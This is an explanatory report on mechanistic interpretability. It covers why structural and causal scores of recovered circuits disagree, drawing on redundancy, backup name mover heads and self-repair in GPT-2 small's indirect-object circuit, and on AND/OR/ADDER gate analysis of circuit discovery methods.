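# Redundancy, backup heads and self-repair: why structural and causal scores of a recovered circuit disagree

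## Circuits, ablation and the two kinds of score

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Much of the work on language models is about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, usually a small one, that researchers think produces a single behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Researchers first found circuits by hand. They now also use programs to search for them, and need to judge whether the circuits those programs return are any good. A structural score compares a circuit's parts with those of a circuit researchers already trust. A causal score is based on how the output changes when researchers switch off some of the network.

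A good circuit should get high structural and causal scores, but quite often one doesn't. Much of the problem comes from redundancy. Some networks have two routes to the same answer, and some have components that do almost nothing until other components fail.

### Components, edges and the residual stream

The networks in question are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of this process that circuit researchers still use. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer computes something from the stream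 and adds the result to it without overwriting what is already there.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. The MLP layer works on each position separately. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to treat a single head as a unit and switch it off. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

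From here on, a component is any part of the model that a researcher scores as a unit, usually one attention head or one MLP layer. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Because the stream is a sum, each component's input includes the output of every earlier component, and the connection between any such pair is called an edge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit can be a list of components or a list of edges, and the list of edges is more specific because it also records which earlier outputs each component uses.

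The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They ran GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary", and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Their circuit for this task contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and they left the MLP layers intact.

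Someone who publishes such a list could be claiming that these heads are enough to produce the behaviour, that the behaviour depends on them, or that nothing else in the model does the same job. In a network without redundant components, the three claims are either all true or all false, so nobody needs to say which one they mean. Redundancy allows some of them to be true while others are false.

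### Switching a component off

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative while the model runs. Zero ablation uses the obvious replacement, a vector of zeros, but as Wang and colleagues explain, zero is an arbitrary value. A head may add roughly the same vector on every prompt, and later components may depend on that constant. Zeroing the head removes the constant along with the information.

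Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps whatever is constant across the set and deletes what varies, so the result depends heavily on the choice of set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over the original sentences, where one name always occurs twice, the average would have kept the information that a name repeats, which is a large part of what the model needs for the task.

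Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, typically a corrupted version of the first with a name changed. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer this method, following an argument that replacing the output with zeros or an average pushes the model too far from any state it could actually reach. The result is noisy because it depends on the choice of the other prompt, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 alternative prompts.

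Researchers can also swap activations (the values that components produce) in either direction. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks, and denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see what recovers. Researchers can make these swaps in the circuit or in everything outside it, and on whole components or single edges. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven published studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one such choice, and that the scores depend heavily on these choices.

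Every version of ablation also changes the rest of the model, because the components that stay on recompute their outputs from partly replaced inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. A component may therefore behave differently during the test than it does in the intact model.

### Direct effect and total effect

Ablating a component can change what downstream components do, so there are two measures of how much the component matters. The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream is free to change. The direct effect is the change when the researcher holds all other components at their values from the run without the ablation, so that only the component's own contribution to the output is removed.

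Ablating a component can have a smaller total effect than direct effect, although one would expect the reverse, since losing an important component should also upset the components that depend on it. McGrath and colleagues show this with a very small model. A component x copies the input u (x = u), and the output is y = x + f, where f is a later component that gives 0 while x is intact and u otherwise. Undamaged, the model outputs y = u + 0 = u. If x is set to 0 and f can respond, y = 0 + u = u, so the total effect is zero. If x is set to 0 and f is held at 0, y falls to 0, so the direct effect is −u, a loss of the whole output.

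Self-repair occurs when a later part of the model changes and offsets the loss of an ablated part. McGrath and colleagues named it the hydra effect. An attention head that takes over in this way is a backup head, and it is dormant if it had little effect before the ablation. The primary set is the set of components whose removal causes the backup head to take over.

A gap between direct and total effect does not prove self-repair, however. The same paper describes erasure, in which a later component always cancels x, so that f = −x and y is always 0. Setting x to 0 then gives the same total effect (0) and the same direct effect (−u) as in self-repair. To tell the two cases apart, one has to compare f before and after x is set to 0.

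### Structural scores

A structural score needs a reference circuit, the one that counts as the right answer, and a recovered circuit, the one that a discovery method returned. Given both, the arithmetic is simple:

- Precision is the share of the recovered circuit that also belongs to the reference.
- Recall is the share of the reference that the method recovered.
- Intersection-over-union (IoU) is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them.

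Conmy and colleagues ran their discovery algorithm, ACDC, on a task about comparing years. It returned 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. ACDC's precision was therefore 1, but these figures don't determine its recall, because the circuit found by hand might contain many more edges.

Many discovery methods give every edge or component an importance score and leave the cut-off to the user. ROC-AUC measures the quality of the whole ranking. It is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate (the share of non-members included) as the cut-off loosens. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of the reference circuit outranks a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

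Because a circuit contains only a small share of a model's edges, ROC-AUC can be high even when many of the recovered edges are wrong. Conmy and colleagues' reference circuit for the name task has 1,041 edges. A method that found all of them plus 1,041 wrong ones would have a precision of only 0.5, but a false-positive rate of about 3%.

All of these scores are only as accurate as the reference circuit. The reference is certain when researchers built the circuit into the model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model around a known circuit to provide such a reference for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They do not use overlap for their ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. When the circuit was not built in, the reference comes from earlier research, and Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably contain superfluous edges and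 lack some important ones.

### Causal scores

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's output. Write F(S) for the average logit difference when only the components in S are left on, M for the full model and C for the circuit. Wang and colleagues use the plain difference |F(M) − F(C)|. For their 26 heads it was 0.46, which means that the circuit kept 87% of the original 3.56. Mueller and colleagues use a ratio instead,

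(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

where ∅ is the model with every component ablated. At 0 the circuit recovers nothing, and at 1 it matches the full model. The ratio can also go above 1, because some components push against the correct answer and a circuit without them does better than the model. Whether that is a merit depends on the purpose. Someone looking for the parts that help with a task will welcome it, and someone who wants to describe what the model really does should count it as an error. Mueller and colleagues report a separate score for each.

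To test necessity, we ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model on, and check whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, F(M∖C) should be close to F(∅), where M∖C is M without the components in C. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) gives a statistical version, the independence test. If the circuit is solely responsible for the task, the performance of the remaining components should be statistically independent of the performance of the full model.

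Completeness is stricter than either. Wang and colleagues require that circuit and model go on behaving alike after the same damage. For any set K of components from the circuit, remove K from both and compare. The gap,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|,

is the incompleteness score for that K, and a complete circuit keeps it small for every K. With K empty this is just faithfulness. With K equal to the whole circuit it compares the fully ablated model with M∖C, which is the necessity test. So completeness contains both of the other tests and adds everything in between. The price is the number of sets to try: 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers sample them or search for bad ones.

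*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a "completeness accuracy", measured by running the model on only the edges outside the circuit. Despite its name, this is a necessity test under the definitions above.

### A model with two paths

Suppose a model has two redundant paths, A and B. Each can produce a logit difference of 3 without the other, and together they still produce 3 because a later step passes on only the larger value. Another component, D, contributes nothing, and with everything ablated the logit difference is 0. The reference circuit is {A, B}, since both paths are active. Wang and colleagues introduced completeness with a model of this shape.

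A discovery method like ACDC starts from the full model, tries removing each part in turn, and permanently drops a part if the output barely changes. If it tries B first, the output stays at 3, so it removes B. It also removes D. Removing A would now reduce the output to 0, so it keeps A, and the recovered circuit is {A}. If the method had started with A, it would have returned {B}.

Everything in {A} belongs to the reference, so precision is 1. Half of the reference is missing, so recall and IoU are both 0.5. If we rank A first and tie the other two, the ROC-AUC is 0.75, because A is above D and B ties with D. Ranking the components by the effect of ablating each one individually would lower the ROC-AUC to 0.5, because removing A, B or D changes nothing and all three tie. Yet {A} is perfectly faithful, because A alone gives a logit difference of 3.

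{A} does worse on the other causal scores. If we remove A from the full model, B still produces 3, so {A} fails the necessity test. To test completeness, we take K = {A}. The circuit without A is empty and gives 0, while the full model without A gives 3, so the incompleteness score is 3, the worst possible in this model.

Now suppose the example is the same except that B is dormant, writing nothing while A works and 3 once A is removed. GPT-2 small has heads that behave somewhat like this. Suppose also that the earlier researchers looked only at what is active in the undamaged model, so their reference lists only A. The discovery method again returns {A}.

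| Score of the recovered circuit {A} | Both paths active, reference {A, B} | B dormant, reference {A} |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 1 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.75 | 1 |
| Faithfulness (ratio) | 1 | 1 |
| Logit difference after removing A from the model | 3 (fails) | 3 (fails) |
| Incompleteness at K = {A} | 3 | 3 |

Every structural score is now perfect, but the causal scores can't change, because in both models the logit difference is 3 if A or B is on and 0 if neither is. No ablation experiment that records only the logit difference can distinguish the two models. Measuring B's output in the undamaged model can, since it is zero in the model with the dormant path and nonzero in the other. In the model with the dormant path, {B} is also a perfectly faithful circuit, even though it has no overlap with the reference, because testing it means ablating A, which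 turns B on.

So the scores can disagree in two ways. When both paths are active, a circuit that misses half the reference is still perfectly faithful. When B is dormant, a circuit that matches the reference exactly fails the necessity test, and so does the reference itself. The scores alone don't show why they disagree. Low recall might mean that the method missed something real, or that the reference includes more than the behaviour needs. A failed necessity test might mean that the reference lacks a component, or that the ablation put the model into a state that never occurs in normal operation.

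Researchers disagree about which score should decide. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, hold that a causal explanation has to include the backups, so a circuit without them is incomplete however well it accounts for the undamaged model. Hanna and colleagues judge circuits by faithfulness because it is what justifies studying a circuit in place of the whole model, and they do not accept overlap as a substitute. Chen and colleagues deny that there is a single right circuit to match, so they hold that two circuits that share almost no edges can both be valid accounts of the same behaviour.

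## Backup heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects

All sides of this disagreement use the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small as an example. In "John gave a drink to Mary", Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. The team built its sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names.

The circuit roughly follows three steps to pick the right name: it lists the names so far, removes any that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. Different groups of heads carry out different steps.

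### The 26 heads

The table uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from 0.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
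| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass the signal to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and write against it |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Supply the name when the name movers are off |

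These lists add up to 26 heads. Wang and colleagues count 28, also in seven classes, in the abstract listed for the 2023 conference version.

The S-inhibition heads mostly transmit the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser degree, its identity. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the correct position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1 for the correct name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for a reversed one. With both signals reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

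The team found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It takes a few runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store what every head writes.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give one head its output from the other version, and hold all the other attention heads at their original values.
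3. Let the MLP layers recompute, and see how far the logit difference moves.

The result is the head's direct effect, except that the MLP layers may also react to the patch. Only a few late heads had a large direct effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Using the same procedure to measure effects on the inputs of the name movers, instead of on the output, then identified the S-inhibition heads, and repeating it traced the circuit back to the early layers.

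The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check that they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the representations of single names through each head's weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative heads pass the same test with the sign reversed. The team speculates that these heads help the model hedge, since training heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

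Path patching holds all the other heads fixed, so it cannot show how they would respond to the loss of the head being tested.

### Knocking out the name movers

Most classes contain several heads that do similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers, the heads that write the answer. They mean-ablated all three they had found at once. The logit difference fell by only about 5%, from 3.56 to roughly 3.4, though one would expect it to collapse.

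They then repeated the path patching with the name movers still off. Heads that had contributed only slightly before now contributed the most. The team kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, and called them backup name movers. They describe this choice as arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but McGrath and colleagues later found self-repair in a model trained without it.

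The eight heads are a mixed group. Before the knockout:

- 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers.
- 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both.
- 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies that, which is the wrong answer.
- 9.7 attends to the second "John". The main text of the paper describes it as copying that name, while the appendix has it writing negatively, which would push "John" down and so help "Mary".

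So only half of the backups look like spare name movers in the undamaged model. A head's behaviour there can also be a poor guide to its behaviour after the knockout, and 11.2 is the clearest case. In one test series, Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers from the circuit and then removed backup heads one at a time. The circuit's logit difference was 2.11 without the name movers, and removing six of the backups lowered it to 0.81. The largest single drop, from 1.37 to 0.95, came from removing 11.2, which had favoured the wrong name before the knockout but now supported the right one.

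Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have reacted to the knockout. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, so they never receive the output of those two. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of self-repair that reuses this circuit, excludes 9.0 and 9.7 from its test for that reason. The third name mover, 10.0, is a layer later and can't affect them either, so their output is the same before and after the knockout. They could still make the list because Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the knockout, whether or not it had grown. These two are better described as weak redundant paths that are always on than as backups.

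### A smaller circuit with a better score

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one, which has the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two of the four induction heads and two of the three duplicate token heads. It has no backup or negative heads. All 13 of its heads are among the 26 in the full circuit, so with the full circuit as the reference, its precision is 1 and its recall and IoU are both 0.5. These are also the values for {A} in the example with two active paths.

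Yet the naive circuit is more faithful than the full circuit. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's 3.56, and the full circuit's is 0.46 below the model's.

The negative heads probably explain most of this. Faithfulness, as measured here, compares two totals, and a total can be right because errors of opposite sign cancel. In the tests just described, removing both negative heads from the full circuit raised its logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07, well above the model's own. Also removing the induction head 5.8 lowered the figure to 3.83, and removing 5.9 instead of 5.8 lowered it to 3.33. The naive circuit omits the negative heads, which raises its score, but it also omits half the induction heads, a duplicate token head and all the backups, which lowers it. The resulting score is about 3.56. Wang and colleagues don't break the 0.1 down in this way, so this is an inference from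 their figures.

Those figures are also inconsistent. A circuit 0.46 short of 3.56 should have a logit difference of 3.10, but the removal tests start from 2.62 for what should be the same circuit. The changes measured within the removal tests are therefore safer to rely on than the absolute levels. Either way, removing the negative heads changes the circuit's logit difference by 1.45, far more than the 0.36 that separates the two faithfulness scores.

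A chance match between the circuit's total score and the model's is less help in the completeness test, which compares the two after removing the same heads from both. Wang and colleagues chose the heads to remove by drawing ten sets at random, by taking whole classes, and by running a greedy search that builds up a damaging set one head at a time.

When random sets of heads or whole classes were knocked out of both the circuit and the model, the full circuit's logit difference stayed close to the model's. The naive circuit's did not, and it was often much lower. For the name movers, this is because the model still has other heads that can supply "Mary", and the naive circuit has none of them.

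The greedy search showed that both circuits were incomplete. For the full circuit, it found sets of heads with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, and the naive circuit did about as badly. The sets mix heads from different classes, and the team could not say what they had in common. One set consists of both previous token heads, the induction head 5.5 and the negative head 10.7. It contains no name movers or backups, which suggests that the model also has redundancy in the earlier steps that the 26 heads don't cover.

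So the ranking of the two circuits depends on the test. The naive circuit scores better on faithfulness, the full circuit scores better on the milder completeness tests, and the two score almost the same on the hardest one. Adding the backup heads fixed the failure that had led to their discovery, but it did not make the circuit complete.

### The hand-off, measured again

Several groups repeated the knockout in 2026. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and a single sentence template, with four samples of 96 prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for interpretability experiments, used mean ablation and found no loss, as the logit difference rose from 3.484 to 3.520. But when the same study corrupted heads one at a time, the three name movers had the strongest effects in favour of the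 correct name. The loss varies with the method but is small in all of these experiments.

Gong and colleagues also measured what the heads write directly towards the correct name, before and after the removal.

| | Undamaged model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

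The first three rows don't add up to the last because other parts of the model, such as the MLP layers, contribute too.

The backup heads were already active in the intact model, where together they wrote more than a fifth as much as the name movers. Their contribution roughly tripled after the removal. Head 10.6 is typical, going from +0.07 to +0.21. When Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the backups' outputs grew at every step, and the average damage from ablating one more backup head rose from 0.047 to 0.104. These heads are only partly dormant in the intact model, unlike component B in the earlier example, which wrote nothing until A was gone.

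In Gong and colleagues' figures, the eight backup heads gained 1.11 and the remaining 133 heads gained 1.16, so about half of the compensation came from outside the backup group. They nevertheless credit the eight backups with keeping the logit difference up.

Part of that other half very likely comes from the negative heads, which belong to the 133. Wang and colleagues noticed that both of them push less against the correct name after the knockout, and that 10.7 even starts to favour it. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), which tests ways of predicting the effect of removing groups of heads, describes the negative heads as suppressing names that earlier components have begun to copy. Removing the name movers leaves them less to suppress. *Mechanistic Tomography* and *ObserverBench* (2026) both reproduced the backup effect with the same lists of heads. But when *Mechanistic Tomography* ranked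 the interactions between groups, the one between name movers and negative heads came first, ahead of the one between name movers and backups.

Some of the repair comes from backup heads that supply the answer, and some comes from negative heads that stop suppressing it. A complete circuit would therefore have to include both kinds of head.

Because of this compensation, removing one group at a time is a misleading way to measure how much each group matters. In tests by Gong and colleagues, removing the three name movers caused a drop of 0.28, while removing the S-inhibition heads caused a drop of 1.31 and removing the induction heads 1.34. By that measure, the name movers, which write the answer, matter less than a quarter as much as either of the other two groups, which help them find it. Removing the eight backup heads while the name movers were still active caused a drop of only 0.30.

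Removing both groups together reduced the logit difference by 1.30. The losses from ablating each of the eleven heads alone add up to 0.67, so the joint removal did 1.9 times as much damage. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint loss was close to the sum of the individual losses. Scoring heads one at a time in the intact model misses this extra damage, and Gong and colleagues designed their co-ablation method to detect it. With all eleven heads removed, about half of the original logit difference remained, and the model still gave the correct name the higher logit in 71% of the prompts.

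## First view: a circuit must include every redundant path

A circuit that includes only the three name movers as the heads that write the answer can reproduce GPT-2 small's behaviour almost exactly, as the naive circuit of Wang and colleagues does. But it also implies that the model will fail without those three heads, which is false. On the first view, this false prediction is a fault in the circuit. Omitting a reference component counts as an error even if the recovered circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly, because that component affects what the model does when the listed ones are removed.

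Such errors matter most to people who want to change a model. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model unlearn harmful answers by removing the circuit that produces them. The model's accuracy at giving those answers was 92.7% before the removal. It fell to 29% and 31% when they removed the circuits found by two standard methods, and to 13% when they removed the circuit found by their own method, which looks for redundant paths. They call this a toy experiment, and they did not measure what else the model lost, so part of the difference could come from broader damage to the model.

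### Two rocks and one bottle

Using ablation to test for causes relies on the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1973. In this theory, an event E depends on an event C if E happens when C does and would not have happened without C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that circuit researchers have adopted this theory without allowing for its known problems, including redundancy.

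In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough, the breaking is overdetermined. The bottle still breaks after removing either throw alone, so neither throw counts as a cause under the test. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's, and the bottle would still break without her throw.

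The example with two active paths is a case of overdetermination, and the version with a dormant path is a case of preemption. Mueller classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption, and writes that a simple ablation would find the first cause but not the backup. This is right if the backup compensates for only part of the ablated component's effect, or if the researcher holds the backup fixed and measures the direct effect. If the backup is free to respond and compensates fully, the output doesn't change and the ablation finds neither cause.

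Lewis held that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. So an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the component has no causal role.

Mueller argues that the problem arises for effects that come in degrees, as they do in a neural network, as well as for all-or-nothing events like a breaking bottle. Suppose either of two neurons can raise a third close to its maximum. Removing either one alone then has only a small effect, and since researchers usually keep only components whose effects are above some threshold, they drop both.

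Preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see whether new ones start to matter. With overdetermination there is no such starting point, so the researcher has to search over sets of components, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

Mueller objects to settling for a circuit with slightly lower recall because the missing parts would not be a random sample. If models store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, ablation studies will keep missing the more redundant kinds, and their account of the model will be biased as well as incomplete.

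It is less clear how often this happens. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so each one can be detected on its own.

The preemption cases are well documented, but they support the first view less directly. Most people would say that Suzy's rock broke the bottle and Billy's didn't. If a circuit is a list of what caused the output, a fully dormant backup doesn't belong on it. Mueller still includes the backup in the causal graph, which makes sense if the graph is meant to predict the effects of interventions.

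### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues give the problem a more exact form. They take a component B that receives input from several earlier components, the senders, and treat each sender as either on or ablated. They then define three gates by how B responds:

- In an AND gate, B affects the output only if every sender is on.
- In an OR gate, B has its full effect as long as at least one sender is on.
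- In an ADDER gate, the senders' contributions add up, so every loss weakens B.

With two senders, B takes the values below. The figures in brackets are B's measured effects on the output of GPT-2 small on the name task. They are in KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

| Gate | Both senders on | One on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 (0.50) | 0 (0.02 to 0.04) | 0 (0) |
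| OR | 1 (0.28) | 1 (0.27) | 0 (0) |
| ADDER | 2 (0.65) | 1 (0.32 to 0.36) | 0 (0) |

Noising starts from the left of the table, with both senders on, and corrupts one of them. B falls from 1 to 0 in an AND gate and from 2 to 1 in an ADDER gate, so the search finds both senders. In an OR gate, corrupting either sender alone leaves B at 1, so each sender looks useless. Denoising starts from the right, with both senders corrupted, and restores one. B rises from 0 to 1 in an OR or ADDER gate but stays at 0 in an AND gate. The May 2025 version of *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* states this asymmetry as a formal corollary. It concludes that most discovery methods cannot recover a full OR gate because they use noising.

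Chen, Zhu and colleagues use the same asymmetry to label edges. They run both kinds of search and call an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. Part of the pattern in the brackets therefore follows from how they chose the edges, since ablating a single edge was bound to matter for AND and not for OR. The second ablation, which is more informative, adds almost nothing in the AND gates and removes the whole effect in the OR gates.

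Conmy and colleagues had already built an OR gate into a tiny transformer. Two heads each output 1, and an MLP layer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) from their outputs x and y, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. ACDC kept only one of the heads, and a method that ranks components by gradients found neither. Chen, Zhu and colleagues extended the model to the other gates, AND (ReLU(x + y − 1)) and ADDER (ReLU(x + y)), and the results matched the theory.

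Denoising also misses some redundant components. A fully dormant backup writes nothing in the clean run, so copying its clean output into the corrupted run has no effect. Denoising can therefore reveal overdetermination but not complete preemption. Mueller's advice covers more cases because it includes injecting high activations into inactive components. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are only partly dormant, so denoising should detect some of their contribution.

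### The smallest faithful circuit and the smallest necessary one

Chen, Zhu and colleagues use the gates to derive which edges a circuit needs, at minimum, to pass each test. Their "completeness" test measures the damage done by removing the circuit from the model, which this report calls the necessity test.

To be faithful, the circuit needs every AND edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each OR gate. If it has only one of an AND gate's two edges, the gate's output B stays off, so adding the other edge improves the match with the model. Adding the second edge of an OR gate makes the circuit larger without improving the match.

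To pass the necessity test, a circuit must include every OR edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each AND gate. Removing one AND edge from the model switches B off, but B stays on until both OR edges are removed.

The example has six edges. A1 and A2 feed an AND gate B1, A3 and A4 feed an OR gate B2, and B1 and B2 feed an ADDER gate C that produces the output. The smallest faithful circuit leaves out A3 or A4, and the smallest circuit that passes the necessity test leaves out A1 or A2. Both have five of the six edges, a recall of 0.83. The first cannot be used to predict what happens when its one OR path fails, and the second cannot produce the behaviour by itself. Only the six-edge circuit avoids both problems. This is a good argument for the first view, because passing one causal test with the fewest possible edges guarantees that something is missing.

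It also explains why faithful circuits can differ. A circuit can keep either sender of a two-sender OR gate and remain faithful, so a model with ten such gates has 1,024 equally small and equally faithful circuits.

### What existing methods recover

Chen, Zhu and colleagues sort discovery methods into three families. Greedy search, as in ACDC, tests edges one at a time. Gradient methods, such as edge attribution patching (EAP), estimate the effect of every edge at once. Mask methods, such as Edge Pruning, learn a weight for each edge that sets how much of it is kept. Their training objective favors faithful circuits with few edges.

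| Search | AND edges | OR edges | ADDER edges | Faithful | Passes necessity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, greedy or mask | All | Some | All | Yes | No |
| Noising, gradient | All | None | All | No | No |
| Denoising, greedy or mask | Some | All | All | No | Yes |
| Denoising, gradient | None | All | All | No | No |

Greedy search keeps one OR edge because it has already removed the other when it tests that one. Mask methods keep one because the circuit would stop working without it, and drop the rest to reduce the number of edges. Gradient methods estimate each edge's effect with all the others intact, so every OR edge seems unnecessary and they drop them all.

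The remedy is to score each edge in both directions. Write D for the KL divergence between two outputs. The combined search looks for the circuit that minimizes

D(model on clean input, circuit on clean input) + D(model on corrupted input, circuit on corrupted input)

for a given number of edges. In the first term, the edges outside the circuit carry corrupted activations, and in the second they carry clean ones. ACDC then keeps an edge if the two effects together pass the threshold, and EAP adds two gradient estimates. For Edge Pruning, the team learns two sets of weights separately and averages them, because training on both goals at once makes the gradients interfere. The cost is at most double that of the original method, far less than trying combinations of edges.

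They tested this on GPT-2 small with the name task, the year-comparison task and a grammatical agreement task. On the name task, they removed circuits of 1,000 edges and measured the accuracy of the rest of the model. Lower accuracy is better here, since removing the circuit should also remove the behaviour.

| Method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
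| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Most of the gain comes from denoising, but combining it with noising is still useful because circuits found by denoising alone were clearly less faithful. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, except with EAP, where they were much more faithful, as one would expect if EAP had missed the OR gates altogether under noising.

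The team also computed Wang and colleagues' incompleteness score over 30 random sets of components. The combined method scored 0.3, and the three original methods scored between 1.2 and 1.6. The team prefers the necessity test because the older score varies so much with the choice of sets. With only five sets, for example, ACDC scored 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6.

If part of the variation between circuits comes from arbitrary choices at OR gates, finding the full gates should reduce it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges that differed between pairs of circuits. For 1,000-edge circuits on the name task, the combined search lowered the average by about 22 edges for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for Edge Pruning. They report only these reductions, so we can't tell how many differences remained.

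When they compared the gates with the published circuit for the name task, AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. An induction head, for example, needs input from both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. This fits the idea that OR gates contain redundant components. But their examples do not include backup name movers taking over from name movers, and they class the three name movers' edges to the output as ADDER.

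The gates shouldn't be read too literally. The share of each type depends heavily on the method. ACDC returns the three types in nearly equal numbers, while EAP and Edge Pruning return far fewer OR edges. Some ADDER edges are also mislabeled if the two searches return circuits of different sizes, so the team keeps the sizes about equal. The team also acknowledges that the scheme doesn't cover other kinds of logic. In an XOR gate, B is on when exactly one of two senders is on. Changing one sender changes B from either starting point, so the scheme would label both edges ADDER.

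### Tests against known structure

Researchers apply the first view whenever they grade a discovery method by the parts it finds. The cleanest tests use models whose structure is known in advance. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit follows from the program.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two such models. One computes the share of x's so far in a sequence and has a circuit of 10 edges, and the other reverses a list and has 15. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly (ROC-AUC of 1). With activations from corrupted inputs instead, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.68 for the first model and 0.20 for the second, which is far worse than chance. They also had to scramble the position information in the corrupted inputs, because otherwise a component that reads only positions produces the same output in both runs, and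 swapping its activations can't reveal it.

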